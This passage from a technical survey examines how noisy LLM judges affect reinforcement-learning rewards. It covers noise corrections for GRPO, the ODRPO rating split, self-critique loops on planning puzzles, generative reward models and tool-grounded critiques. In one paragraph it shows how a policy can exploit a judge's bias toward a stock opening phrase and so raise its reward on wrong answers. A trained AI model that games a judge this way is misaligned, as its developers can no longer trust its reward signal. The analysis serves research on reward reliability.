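where m is the group's mean corrected reward. This version changes the balance between questions as well as the overall strength. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.1, ordinary GRPO keeps 70% of the clean signal on a question that the policy gets right half the time, but only 45% on one it gets right 95% of the time. The corrected version aims to restore both to full strength.

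In a small group, the variance estimate can be far off. If one response in eight passes, the formula gives −0.09, but a variance can't be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number, and dividing by its square root can produce a very large advantage. If that number were 0.01, the single passing response would get an advantage of 12.5, compared with 2.65 in ordinary GRPO. With these error rates, the judge passes exactly one response in a group of eight wrong ones about a third of the time, so the correction could strongly reward a wrong response.

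### Estimating the error rates

The two methods also get their error rates in different ways. Cai and colleagues estimate theirs during training, with a fast rule-based checker as the main source of rewards and a small LLM, TinyV, as a court of appeal:

1. The checker marks a batch of responses. Suppose it passes 40 and fails 60.
2. The software sends a random share of the fails to TinyV. If the share is 20%, TinyV sees 12 of them.
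3. Suppose TinyV overturns 2 of the 12. Dividing by the share gives an estimate of 2/0.2 = 10 right responses among the 60 fails.
4. The estimated false-negative rate is 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2.

A moving average then smooths the estimates from successive batches, so the rate can follow the policy as it changes. The calculation assumes that every response the checker passes is correct and that TinyV never overturns a fail by mistake. The first assumption is reasonable for a strict checker of mathematics answers, but not for most LLM judges, which tend to accept wrong answers.

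Before training, El Mansouri and colleagues measure both rates on 20% of the dataset. They take reference answers known to be right and spoil half of them, by changing numbers in mathematics problems or adding bugs to programs. FP is the share of spoiled answers that the judge accepts, and FN is the share of intact answers that it rejects. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gives 747 answers of each kind, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 of its true value with 95% confidence.

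That margin covers only sampling error. A policy's own mistakes are probably more plausible than a reference answer with one number changed, and the policy also writes differently from the reference. The judge's error rates on these altered answers may therefore be a poor estimate of its error rates in training, especially after the policy has improved.

### Gains with real noise

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics problems in their main test without injected errors, and averaged the models' accuracy over six benchmarks. Under "appeals", a response passes if either the checker or TinyV accepts it.

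| Policy | Before training | Checker | LLM judge | Checker with appeals | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction scored highest with every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the uncorrected checker. But when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had eight attempts at each problem, it solved 42.4% with the correction and 42.6% without it.

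Appeals on their own lowered the average for three of the four models, probably because TinyV accepted some wrong answers that the checker had rightly failed. If so, the estimated false-negative rate was also too high, but training with it still worked. In an experiment with injected errors, where the true rate was 0.2, supplying the forward correction with values from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference to accuracy. These results suggest that developers don't need a precise estimate, but also that the estimate contributes little and much of the gain may come from removing the group normalisation. The comparison doesn't include a run with the same update and an arbitrary constant in place of the estimate, which would separate the two explanations.

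The test also provides little evidence about correcting an LLM judge, because Cai and colleagues did not apply either correction to rewards taken directly from an LLM. Those rewards gave the worst results of the four methods and left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training.

El Mansouri and colleagues come closer to that case. They used reward models as judges and converted their scores into passes and fails. One of these models, AceMath-7B-RM, errs mainly by rejecting right answers. The table shows accuracy with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

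| Task | Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
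| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

All six results improved, which is encouraging. But the correction in Dr. GRPO amounts to a stronger update with a weaker KL penalty, and the comparison doesn't show whether tuning those two settings would have worked equally well.

The experiments with ordinary GRPO also happen to show how much results vary between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues trained one set of policies with corrected rewards and the usual standard deviation, which they prove gives the same advantages as no correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They interpret the fall as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too, but it is more likely to be chance. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than this 3.7-point difference between two equivalent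 methods.

Removing noise also does not easily explain one result with injected errors. Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% on GSM8K with correct rewards and 71.0% with noisy rewards after correction. On average the corrected update only matches the clean one, so the additional 5.3 points must have another cause. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction can also regularise the policy, which helps it do well on new problems, but variation between runs could also explain the result.

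### Errors that depend on the question or the answer

Both corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent of everything except whether the response is right. Xin found an overall correlation of 0.530 between a rule-based checker's errors on the same problem, but it varied widely with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with a percent sign or a written unit, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that can't parse a kind of expression tends to reject every right answer written that way, and eight responses to one problem usually have the same form.

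If the checker rejects all eight right answers in a group because they contain a square root, the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no update from the group. Xin found that about 65% of groups had equal rewards. The figure would be roughly 10% if every response to every problem had the same chance of passing. Differences in difficulty explain part of that gap, since a policy gets all eight right on easy problems even with a perfect checker. With the forward correction, the rejected group does produce an update, which pushes the policy away from the eight right answers it sampled. These pushes cancel over many such groups, but they add noise to each update.

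A correction based on a single pair of error rates is also limited because the judge's error rates vary between questions. Suppose J is 0.9 on four fifths of the questions and −0.1 on the rest, where the judge has misunderstood what counts as right. The average J is 0.7, and dividing by it gives the signal a strength of 1.29 on the first group and −0.14 on the second. The average strength is now 1, as intended, but the update still pushes the policy toward wrong answers on a fifth of the questions, slightly faster than before the correction.

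Errors that depend on the style of a response are more harmful. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong responses that open with a certain phrase and 10% of other wrong responses. If a fifth of the wrong responses contain the phrase, FP is 0.2 overall. With J = 0.7, the corrected reward for a wrong response averages +0.57 with the phrase and −0.14 without it. Using the phrase therefore raises a wrong response's average reward by 0.71, compared with 0.5 before the correction. As the policy learns to use the phrase, FP rises, so an estimate made before training becomes outdated. Cai and colleagues show that the bias left by their method depends on how strongly the judge's errors are associated with such features among equally right responses, and they recommend making the judge more robust when the association is strong.

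They also tested errors tied to the format of the answer, with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.05 or 0.45. A fixed function of the text determined which verdicts were reversed, so the same response always got the same error. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Correcting for an average error rate can't identify which formats the checker misjudges, so the change in normalisation probably accounts for much of the gain here too.

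Xin's correlations come from rule-based checkers. An LLM judge's sampling errors should lower the correlation, but if the judge misreads the question, that can still affect the scores of all eight responses.

Some evidence suggests that an LLM judge's scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean score of each prompt's responses, so only the weaker, within-prompt correlation can guide the policy. The study tested how well the scores pick the best response, but did not train a policy on them.

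To find the J that applies to GRPO, a developer has to check the judge on right and wrong responses to the same question, because J measured over the whole dataset can be too high. For example, a judge might pass every response to an easy question and fail every response to a hard one. If the policy is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, and there are equally many of each, then FP and FN are both 0.1 over the whole dataset and J is 0.8. But the responses in a GRPO group all answer the same question, so they all get the same verdict and the policy learns nothing from them.

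### How one stray rating distorts a group

A single error in a yes-or-no reward is at most 1, but on a scale from 1 to 10 it can be as large as 9, and large errors do occur. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response at temperature 1. For one response, the 16 scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5, the highest possible on this scale, which means about half the scores were 1 and the other half were 10.

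They measured agreement between the 16 scorings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every scoring ranks the eight responses in the same order and 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement. The median was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of scorings. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training requires a W of at least 0.9. All eight responses came from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so some of the disagreement is probably due to responses being nearly equal in quality.

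One stray score can distort the advantages of every response in a group. Suppose a judge rates eight responses 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives the sixes an advantage of −1.41 and the eights +1.41. If the judge instead rates one of the eights as 1, the mean drops to 6.13 and the standard deviation almost triples, to 2.03. The misjudged response gets an advantage of −2.53. The sixes now get −0.06, so the update barely discourages them, and the gap between the sixes and the remaining eight shrinks from 2.83 to 0.99.

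### Splitting the scale into pass levels

ODRPO, short for ordinal decomposition for robust policy optimization, treats a rating as a series of yes-or-no results. It works in five steps:

1. Turn each rating into ten results: whether it is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. A response rated 7 passes the first seven levels and fails the last three.
2. At each level, compute the mean and standard deviation of the group's results and give each response an advantage, as GRPO does with verdicts. A level that every response passes, or that none passes, contributes nothing.
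3. Multiply the advantages at each level by a weight.
4. Add up the ten weighted advantages of each response.
5. Rescale the totals across the whole training batch.

If m is the share of the group that passes level k, the basic weight is

weight = √k × (0.1 + 4m(1 − m))

The factor 4m(1 − m) is largest when half the group passes, and √k gives more weight to higher levels. A second version multiplies 4m(1 − m) by e^(−(M − k)/2) at levels below the group's median rating M, which reduces the weight of levels that most responses already pass.

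The table shows the method applied to the group with the stray rating. The columns have different scales, so only the proportions within a column matter.

| Rating | GRPO | Ten levels, equal weights | Ten levels, median-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.06 | +0.22 | −3.23 |
| 7 | +0.43 | +2.29 | +2.44 |
| 8 | +0.92 | +5.31 | +7.03 |
| 1 (should be 8) | −2.53 | −14.90 | −10.31 |

With equal weights, the gap between the sixes and the eight is 5.09, slightly larger than the 4.62 that the method would give without the stray rating, so the misjudged response no longer reduces the differences between the others. But because it is the only one to fail levels 2 to 6 and is penalized for each failure separately, its penalty is 2.9 times the gap between the sixes and the eight, compared with 2.6 times in GRPO. The median-based weights lower this ratio to 1.0 by discounting the levels where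 only the stray rating fails. In this example, splitting the scale protects the other responses and the weights reduce the penalty on the misjudged one, though that penalty is still large and undeserved.

Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the split. With ratings on several levels, GRPO's updates do not in general follow the gradient of any single objective. With equal weights, ODRPO's updates do, and the objective is the sum over levels of (2/π) × arcsin(√P), where P is the policy's chance of reaching the level. This makes training better behaved mathematically, but the objective can still be wrong, because the judge decides whether a response reaches a level.

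### What ODRPO gained

Patel and colleagues trained two models with the Qwen3 judge and tested them on factual grounding, general conversation and instruction following. They applied ODRPO to GRPO and to MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. The table shows the average score across the three benchmarks, with the median-based weights.

| Policy | Algorithm | Without ODRPO | With ODRPO |
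|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaxRL | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 44.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MaxRL | 43.8% | 45.2% |

The gains range from 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 14.8% is a relative improvement on one benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%. Qwen2.5-7B became worse at following instructions when ODRPO was added to MaxRL. Even a small gain would be worthwhile, because ODRPO needs no extra calls to the judge and training steps take about the same time. However, the table does not show how much the results vary between runs.

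They also compared ODRPO with asking the judge repeatedly and using the most common of 8, 16 or 32 ratings as the reward. They measured the win rate in conversation against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. MaxRL rose from 53.2% with one rating to 54.6% with 16, its best result. ODRPO reached 56.9% or 57.2% with one rating, depending on the weights, and 59.8% with 32 ratings and the median-based weights.

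This makes ODRPO look like a better use of money than repeated ratings, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, MaxRL is a low starting point. Ordinary GRPO with one rating per response also reached 56.9%, so switching algorithms helped about as much as ODRPO did, without splitting any ratings. Second, the researchers combined repeated ratings by taking the most common one instead of the mean. If a judge gives a response seven 6s, five 9s and four 10s, the most common rating is 6 and the mean is 7.9. The mean uses all 16 ratings and can separate responses with the same most common rating, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

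### Ratings or true-or-false verdicts

A judge's ratings can be further off than its yes-or-no verdicts, so a developer might prefer to ask only yes-or-no questions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a list of criteria. The judge either marked whether a response met each criterion or rated how well it met each one from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted sum of the results. They trained two small policies with GRPO and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade them after training.

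Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the benefit depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B, they did better in only three of eight. Each pair of trained policies was compared on two tests, so the seven wins come from only four pairs.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ratings led to a smaller share of tied pairs than true-or-false verdicts in all eight training settings. If four responses all meet a criterion, but some do so more fully than others, true-or-false verdicts give them equal rewards, while ratings of 7, 8, 6 and 9 put them in order. Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, so the extra distinctions were not simply random. However, the ratings were not more accurate. When the judges' answers were compared with the majority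 opinion of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority less often when it gave ratings than when it gave verdicts.

Another explanation also fits the results with GPT-OSS-20B. The model that graded the finished policies belongs to the same family, and ratings may have given the policies more detailed information about preferences the two models share. Grades from people or an unrelated model would help test this explanation.

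A wide scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could choose any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. It could often tell tied responses apart when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, it chose that response 78.5% of the time.

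## Critiques in words: pooling, checking and acting on them

A critique can explain what to change in a response, whereas a score or a verdict can only push a policy towards or away from it. A model can therefore use a critique to revise its answer without any training. In the usual loop, an LLM writes an answer, then alternates between criticising it in a separate call and revising it, until it finds no fault. But repeated critiques are harder to combine than votes, and a false critique can make the next attempt worse.

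### Three critiques of one summary

Suppose a judge criticises the summary "The council put the bridge repair off until March" three times and scores it out of 10. The news item gives the date only as "until spring".

| Call | Critique | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "March" is wrong. Replace it with "spring". | 4 |
| 2 | "March" is wrong. The item gives no date, so delete it. | 5 |
| 3 | The summary is accurate but vague. Change "March" to "1 March". | 8 |

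If 6 is a pass, the majority correctly fails the summary. But the three critiques recommend incompatible edits, so no edit has a majority. The second critique's edit removes the error along with a true fact, and the third's makes the summary worse. A model that receives all three has to determine which one is correct.

Two critiques that name the same fault are stronger evidence against an answer than two votes of "fail". Suppose a judge invents a fault in 40% of its critiques of good answers and picks it at random from ten equally likely ones. Two independent critiques will both reject a good answer 16% of the time, but will name the same invented fault only 1.6% of the time. This advantage disappears if the judge has misread the question, since it may then name the same false fault on every call.

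### Early failures in planning

Planning puzzles are a good test of critiques because a program can check every plan exactly. In Blocksworld, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 such puzzles and criticise them for up to 15 rounds. Its first plans were valid for 40 puzzles and its final plans for 55. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. When an exact checker replaced GPT-4 as the critic, the final plans were valid for 88 puzzles.

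That 84% acceptance rate overstates how lenient the critic was, because the loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan. In a follow-up by the same team, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans and accepted only 18.6% of the invalid ones. Even that rate is high for a loop, because if the model never finds a valid plan and the critic accepts each invalid one with a probability of 18.6%, the critic will accept one within 15 rounds about 95% of the time.

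The follow-up added three tasks: making 24 from four numbers, colouring the points of a graph so that connected points differ, and a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved.

| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Exact checker, "wrong" only | Exact checker, names first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
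| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On three of the four tasks, the model had fewer right answers after self-critique than on its first attempt, though the drop from 5 to 3 could be chance. The drop in graph colouring is too large to be chance. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop usually ran out of rounds and submitted its last attempt. If later attempts had been as good as the first, about 16 would still have been right, but the critiques led the model away from right answers, often by citing connections that did not exist in the graph. An exact checker can't cause this loss because it accepts the first right answer it receives.

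On three tasks, Stechly and colleagues found that fresh attempts with an exact checker did about as well as attempts guided by feedback, and they conclude that the content of a critique matters little. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the total from 60 to 87. In the 2023 experiment, too, 74% of plans were valid after bare "wrong" verdicts and 86% after the checker named an error, although each figure comes from only 50 puzzles. A correct and specific critique can therefore help much more than a verdict, at least when the model can act on it.

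### What better instructions and newer models changed

A year later, self-critique worked much better on the same kind of puzzle. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used October 2024 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and critic. On puzzles with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% with one critique per round and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. Replacing the critic with an exact checker raised accuracy to 91.5%.

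Much of the improvement came from the critic's instructions. For every action in the plan, the critic had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the new arrangement of the blocks. Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions piece by piece and tested each version on 1,000 puzzles with up to seven blocks. About 56% of first plans were valid.

| Critic | Valid plans at the end | Calls per puzzle |
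|---|---|---|
| Full instructions and examples, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Full instructions and examples, two votes | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| Full instructions and examples, one call | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Full instructions, no examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three checking steps | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3.4 |

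The last critic was almost useless, probably because it accepted most plans within a round or two, which would explain its low number of calls. Two votes did as well as five because a tie counted as a rejection, so both calls had to accept a plan. This rule lets through fewer bad outputs but rejects more good ones, as it did when Jiang and colleagues had speech transcripts judged twice. Gemini rarely rejected valid plans, so the rule did little harm here. For GPT-4 in graph colouring, a stricter rule would have made the results worse.

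The results also depended on the model. With the same instructions and one critique per round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld. False acceptances remained the most common error in the Gemini experiments. Planning is also unusually easy to critique because the developer can write down every rule a plan must follow, while an essay has no comparable list.

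Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since solved much larger puzzles than these. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-4.1 had solved 20. These models wrote each plan without an outside critic, so the old failures at five blocks are weak evidence of what a current model can do. But the experiment tested planning, not criticism, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 3.1 Pro would notice its own failures, such as the 115 tasks it left unsolved. Corrêa and colleagues still used an exact checker to discard invalid plans.

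### Turning each critique into a score

One way around conflicting critiques is to pool only their scores. A *generative reward model* is an LLM trained to write a critique that ends in a score, where an ordinary reward model outputs the number directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one called DeepSeek-GRM on top of Gemma 2 27B. It works as follows:

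1. The model reads a prompt and several responses, and writes the principles it will judge them by, such as accuracy about dates.
2. It writes a critique based on those principles and gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10.
3. The software shuffles the responses and repeats the first two steps, up to 32 times.
4. It adds up each response's scores.

In an optional step, a second network, the *meta reward model*, reads each critique and estimates how likely its scores are to be correct. The software then adds up only the scores from the half of the critiques that this network rates highest.

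Suppose the March summary scores 4, 5 and 8 in the three critiques, and the faithful summary, "The council delayed the bridge repair until spring", scores 9, 6 and 5. The totals are 17 and 20, so the faithful summary wins even though it scored lower in the third critique. If the meta model discards that critique, the totals are 9 and 15. Adding scores also makes ties less common, because three scores from 1 to 10 have 28 possible totals, while a single score has only 10 possible values.

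Liu and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-GRM to imitate sampled critiques whose scores picked the right response, leaving out questions that the model always got right. They then used GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise. The labels for the meta model follow the same rule. A critique that invents a fault but ranks the responses correctly therefore counts as good. This is harmless if the developer uses only the scores, but risky if a model will use the critique to revise its answer.

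The table shows average results on four benchmarks that mostly test whether a judge picks the best response. The ordinary judge and DeepSeek-GRM use the same base model.

| Judge | One greedy answer | One sampled answer | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta model | not applicable | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

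Liu and colleagues report that pooling eight samples gains 2.7 points over one sampled answer. The gain is only 0.7 points over one greedy answer, which takes an eighth of the compute. For the ordinary judge, eight samples were slightly worse than one greedy answer. Random sampling lowers the quality of each critique, and part of the benefit of pooling is recovering that loss.

Filtering helped more than adding samples. With the meta model, eight critiques beat 32 unfiltered ones, and even the single critique it ranked highest out of 32 scored 71.5, compared with 71.0 for the total of all 32. On the benchmark with objectively correct answers, 32 samples raised accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.4%, while the meta model raised it to 63.2%. This pattern would be expected from persistent error, where most critiques repeat the same mistake but a second model can sometimes recognise it. Liu and colleagues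 left using the scores in policy training to future work, so the gains were shown only for choosing between finished responses.

### Verdict first or critique first

When an LLM judge writes both a critique and a verdict, the critique can affect the verdict only if it comes first. The model writes from left to right, so it produces the verdict from the text that precedes it.

Zhang and colleagues, who compared ratings with true-or-false verdicts, also trained their two small policies with judges that wrote the critique first, the verdict first, or only the verdict. Writing the verdict first gave the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. Almost all of the benefit came with Qwen2.5-3B, a weak judge, where verdict-first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons and beat critique-first by an average of 1.8 points. With GPT-OSS-20B, verdict-first was best or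 tied for best in four of eight comparisons and scored about the same as critique-first on average.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a faulty critique and then follows it to a faulty verdict. This could explain why asking for the verdict first beat asking for the critique first. It doesn't explain why verdict-first also beat asking for the verdict alone, because no critique precedes the verdict in either format. The difference between those two must come from the wording of the instructions, such as telling the judge that it will have to explain its verdict, or from chance.

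With a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, verdict-first beat critique-first on three of four tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points but lost by 3.5 points on the fourth, so it did slightly worse on average. Zhang and colleagues still describe verdict-first as generally preferable at this size, which seems too generous.

They also measured the judgments themselves. Judgments were most repeatable when judges gave only a verdict, which fits Yorke's finding that judges change their minds more often when they reason first. Verdict-first judges were the least affected by instructions to be stricter or more lenient in seven of eight settings. Their critiques also matched their verdicts more often than those of critique-first judges in seven of eight settings. This last result is weak evidence of better judgment, because a model that has already written "false" only has to find a reason for it. A developer who uses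 the critique for a revision should check the stated reason separately.

### Merging critiques before a revision

Scores can rank the March summary, but they can't repair it. To get a single set of instructions from several critiques, a developer can have an LLM merge them before the writer sees any of them:

1. Split each critique into separate claims about the answer and proposed edits.
2. Group the claims that concern the same words.
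3. Turn each claim into a yes-or-no question and check it against the source, several times if necessary.
4. Pass on only the edits that rest on confirmed claims and don't conflict.

For the March summary, the questions would be "Does the item give March as the date?" and "Does the item give any date?" The answer to the first is no and to the second is yes, which rules out the second and third critiques and leaves "replace March with spring". The third step turns free text into verdicts, which can again be combined by voting. Voting is still less reliable when a judge repeats the same mistake.

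Joining the critiques into one long list takes less work but is probably less useful. In the planning experiments, an exact checker reported either the first error or every error, and the complete list never gave better results. Stechly and colleagues found 83 valid Blocksworld plans with every error listed and 87 with only the first, and the other two tasks where they tried this showed small differences in the same direction. Those lists contained only real errors, whereas a list from an LLM critic would also contain false complaints, so there is even less reason to pass on everything.

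Zhang and colleagues tested a revision method that limits the critic in a similar way. A judge read an answer and the grading criteria, then chose one to three general problems from a fixed set of eight, such as unchecked facts or an unanswered part of the question. In a second call, without the criteria, it wrote specific feedback on those problems. One revision using this feedback raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, the judge chose the problems with access to the criteria later used for grading, which is more help than a critic usually gets. The comparison also didn't include a revision without feedback, so some of the gain may come from making a second attempt.

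### Grounding critiques in tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has a model check its answers with outside tools so that it doesn't have to rely on its own memory. The model answers a question, examines the answer with a tool, writes a critique that includes the tool's output, and revises. It repeats this until it finds no fault or reaches a limit. For factual questions the tool was Google search, and for mathematics it was a Python interpreter that ran the model's program and returned the result or an error message.

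The table includes a run with the same tools in which the researchers used the known answers to revise only wrong responses. The first row shows overlap with the reference answer, and the others show accuracy.

| Task and model | Before revision | Critique, no tool | Critique with tool | With tool, only wrong answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions), ChatGPT | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
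| GSM8K (school mathematics), ChatGPT | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics), text-davinci-003 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 91.0 |

Gou and colleagues call outside feedback crucial, and the results on factual questions support this. Search gave the critic information that the model lacked. Averaged over three sets of questions, ChatGPT gained 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. In mathematics, the interpreter contributed less. ChatGPT got most of its improvement on GSM8K without it, and on SVAMP the older text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without it. A program can run and return 12 while answering the wrong question, and an interpreter can't detect that error.

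They also used a tool, an automatic rater, to make ChatGPT's text less offensive. When ChatGPT revised its text using the rater's report of its worst quality, the chance of at least one seriously offensive continuation in 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT used its own ratings instead, the chance rose to 22.3%. The same rater also measured the final result, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could improve its scores from this rater, but not that readers would find the text less offensive.

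### Keeping the old answer until the new one wins

On SVAMP, revising only wrong answers raised the score by 7 points, while revising every answer lowered it by 3.3 (last column of the table). Changes to answers that were already right therefore lowered the score by roughly 10.3 points. A developer doesn't know in advance which answers are right, but a simple improvement could be to have a judge compare each revision with the old answer and keep the old one unless the judge prefers the revision.

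Let c be the probability that this comparison picks the right answer when one is right and the other wrong. Using the SVAMP figures,

change in accuracy = 7.0 × c − 10.3 × (1 − c)

| Accuracy of the comparison, c | Change from the original 84.0% |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.7 points |
| 60% | +0.1 points |
| 80% | +3.5 points |
| 100% | +7.0 points |

The comparison has to be right about 60% of the time to break even. It needs to be more accurate when the first answers are better, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. A failed comparison also shouldn't end the search, because the writer can try again from the old answer.

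The judge that wrote the critique is a poor choice for comparing the revision with the original answer. If its critique wrongly says that a repair starts on 1 March, the same error will lead it to choose the revision that includes that date. Using a different model, a tool or a test for the comparison makes a mistake less likely to get through both the critique and the comparison. When none is available, the developer can at least show the judge the two answers in both orders, hide which one is newer, and keep the original if the verdicts conflict.

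### Textual gradients

Some researchers compare critiques to gradients, the numbers that tell a training algorithm which way to adjust a network. Stechly and colleagues quote *Reflexion*, a self-critique method from 2023, which describes its feedback as a "semantic" gradient signal. In prompt optimisers such as *TextGrad* (2024), an LLM criticises the outputs that a prompt produces, and a second LLM call uses these critiques, known as *textual gradients*, to edit the prompt.

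The comparison is useful but fails when critiques are noisy. Numerical gradients of +2 and −1 average to +0.5, but a request for shorter answers can't be averaged with a request for more detail. Critiques also have no reliable magnitude, because a complaint about a comma can sound as urgent as one about a false date. An error also has wider effects than it would in a single revision, because the edited prompt affects every later answer.

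Pooling works better here than for a single answer, because the developer can look for complaints that recur across many examples. Suppose a prompt has one real flaw, and a critic identifies it in 12 of 20 failed outputs. For each of the other eight, the critic picks one of ten imaginary flaws at random. Each imaginary flaw then gets 0.8 mentions on average, compared with 12 for the real one. An edit based on a single output would target an imaginary flaw 40% of the time.

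A developer should then test each edited prompt on separate examples and keep it only if it scores higher, but this check is noisy too. With 100 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, a score has a standard error of 5 points. If ten edits make no real difference and their scores vary independently, the best will appear about 8 points better than the original prompt. Testing that edit again on new questions gives a score without this upward bias.

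### When learning from critiques has a guarantee

The theory explains why critiques can be so valuable and what kind of noise a learner can tolerate. For example, a learner trying to open a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts if the only feedback is "open" or "closed". If a critic also lists the digits that are wrong, the learner can test all four positions at once and needs at most ten attempts. Each extra digit on the lock multiplies the 10,000 by ten but leaves the maximum with a critic at ten.

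*Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (2025) formalizes this. The learner never observes the reward directly. It considers many possible descriptions of the task, called hypotheses, prefers those that fit the critiques it has received, and chooses actions accordingly. The paper proves that in some problems learning from critiques can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards, as it is with the lock.

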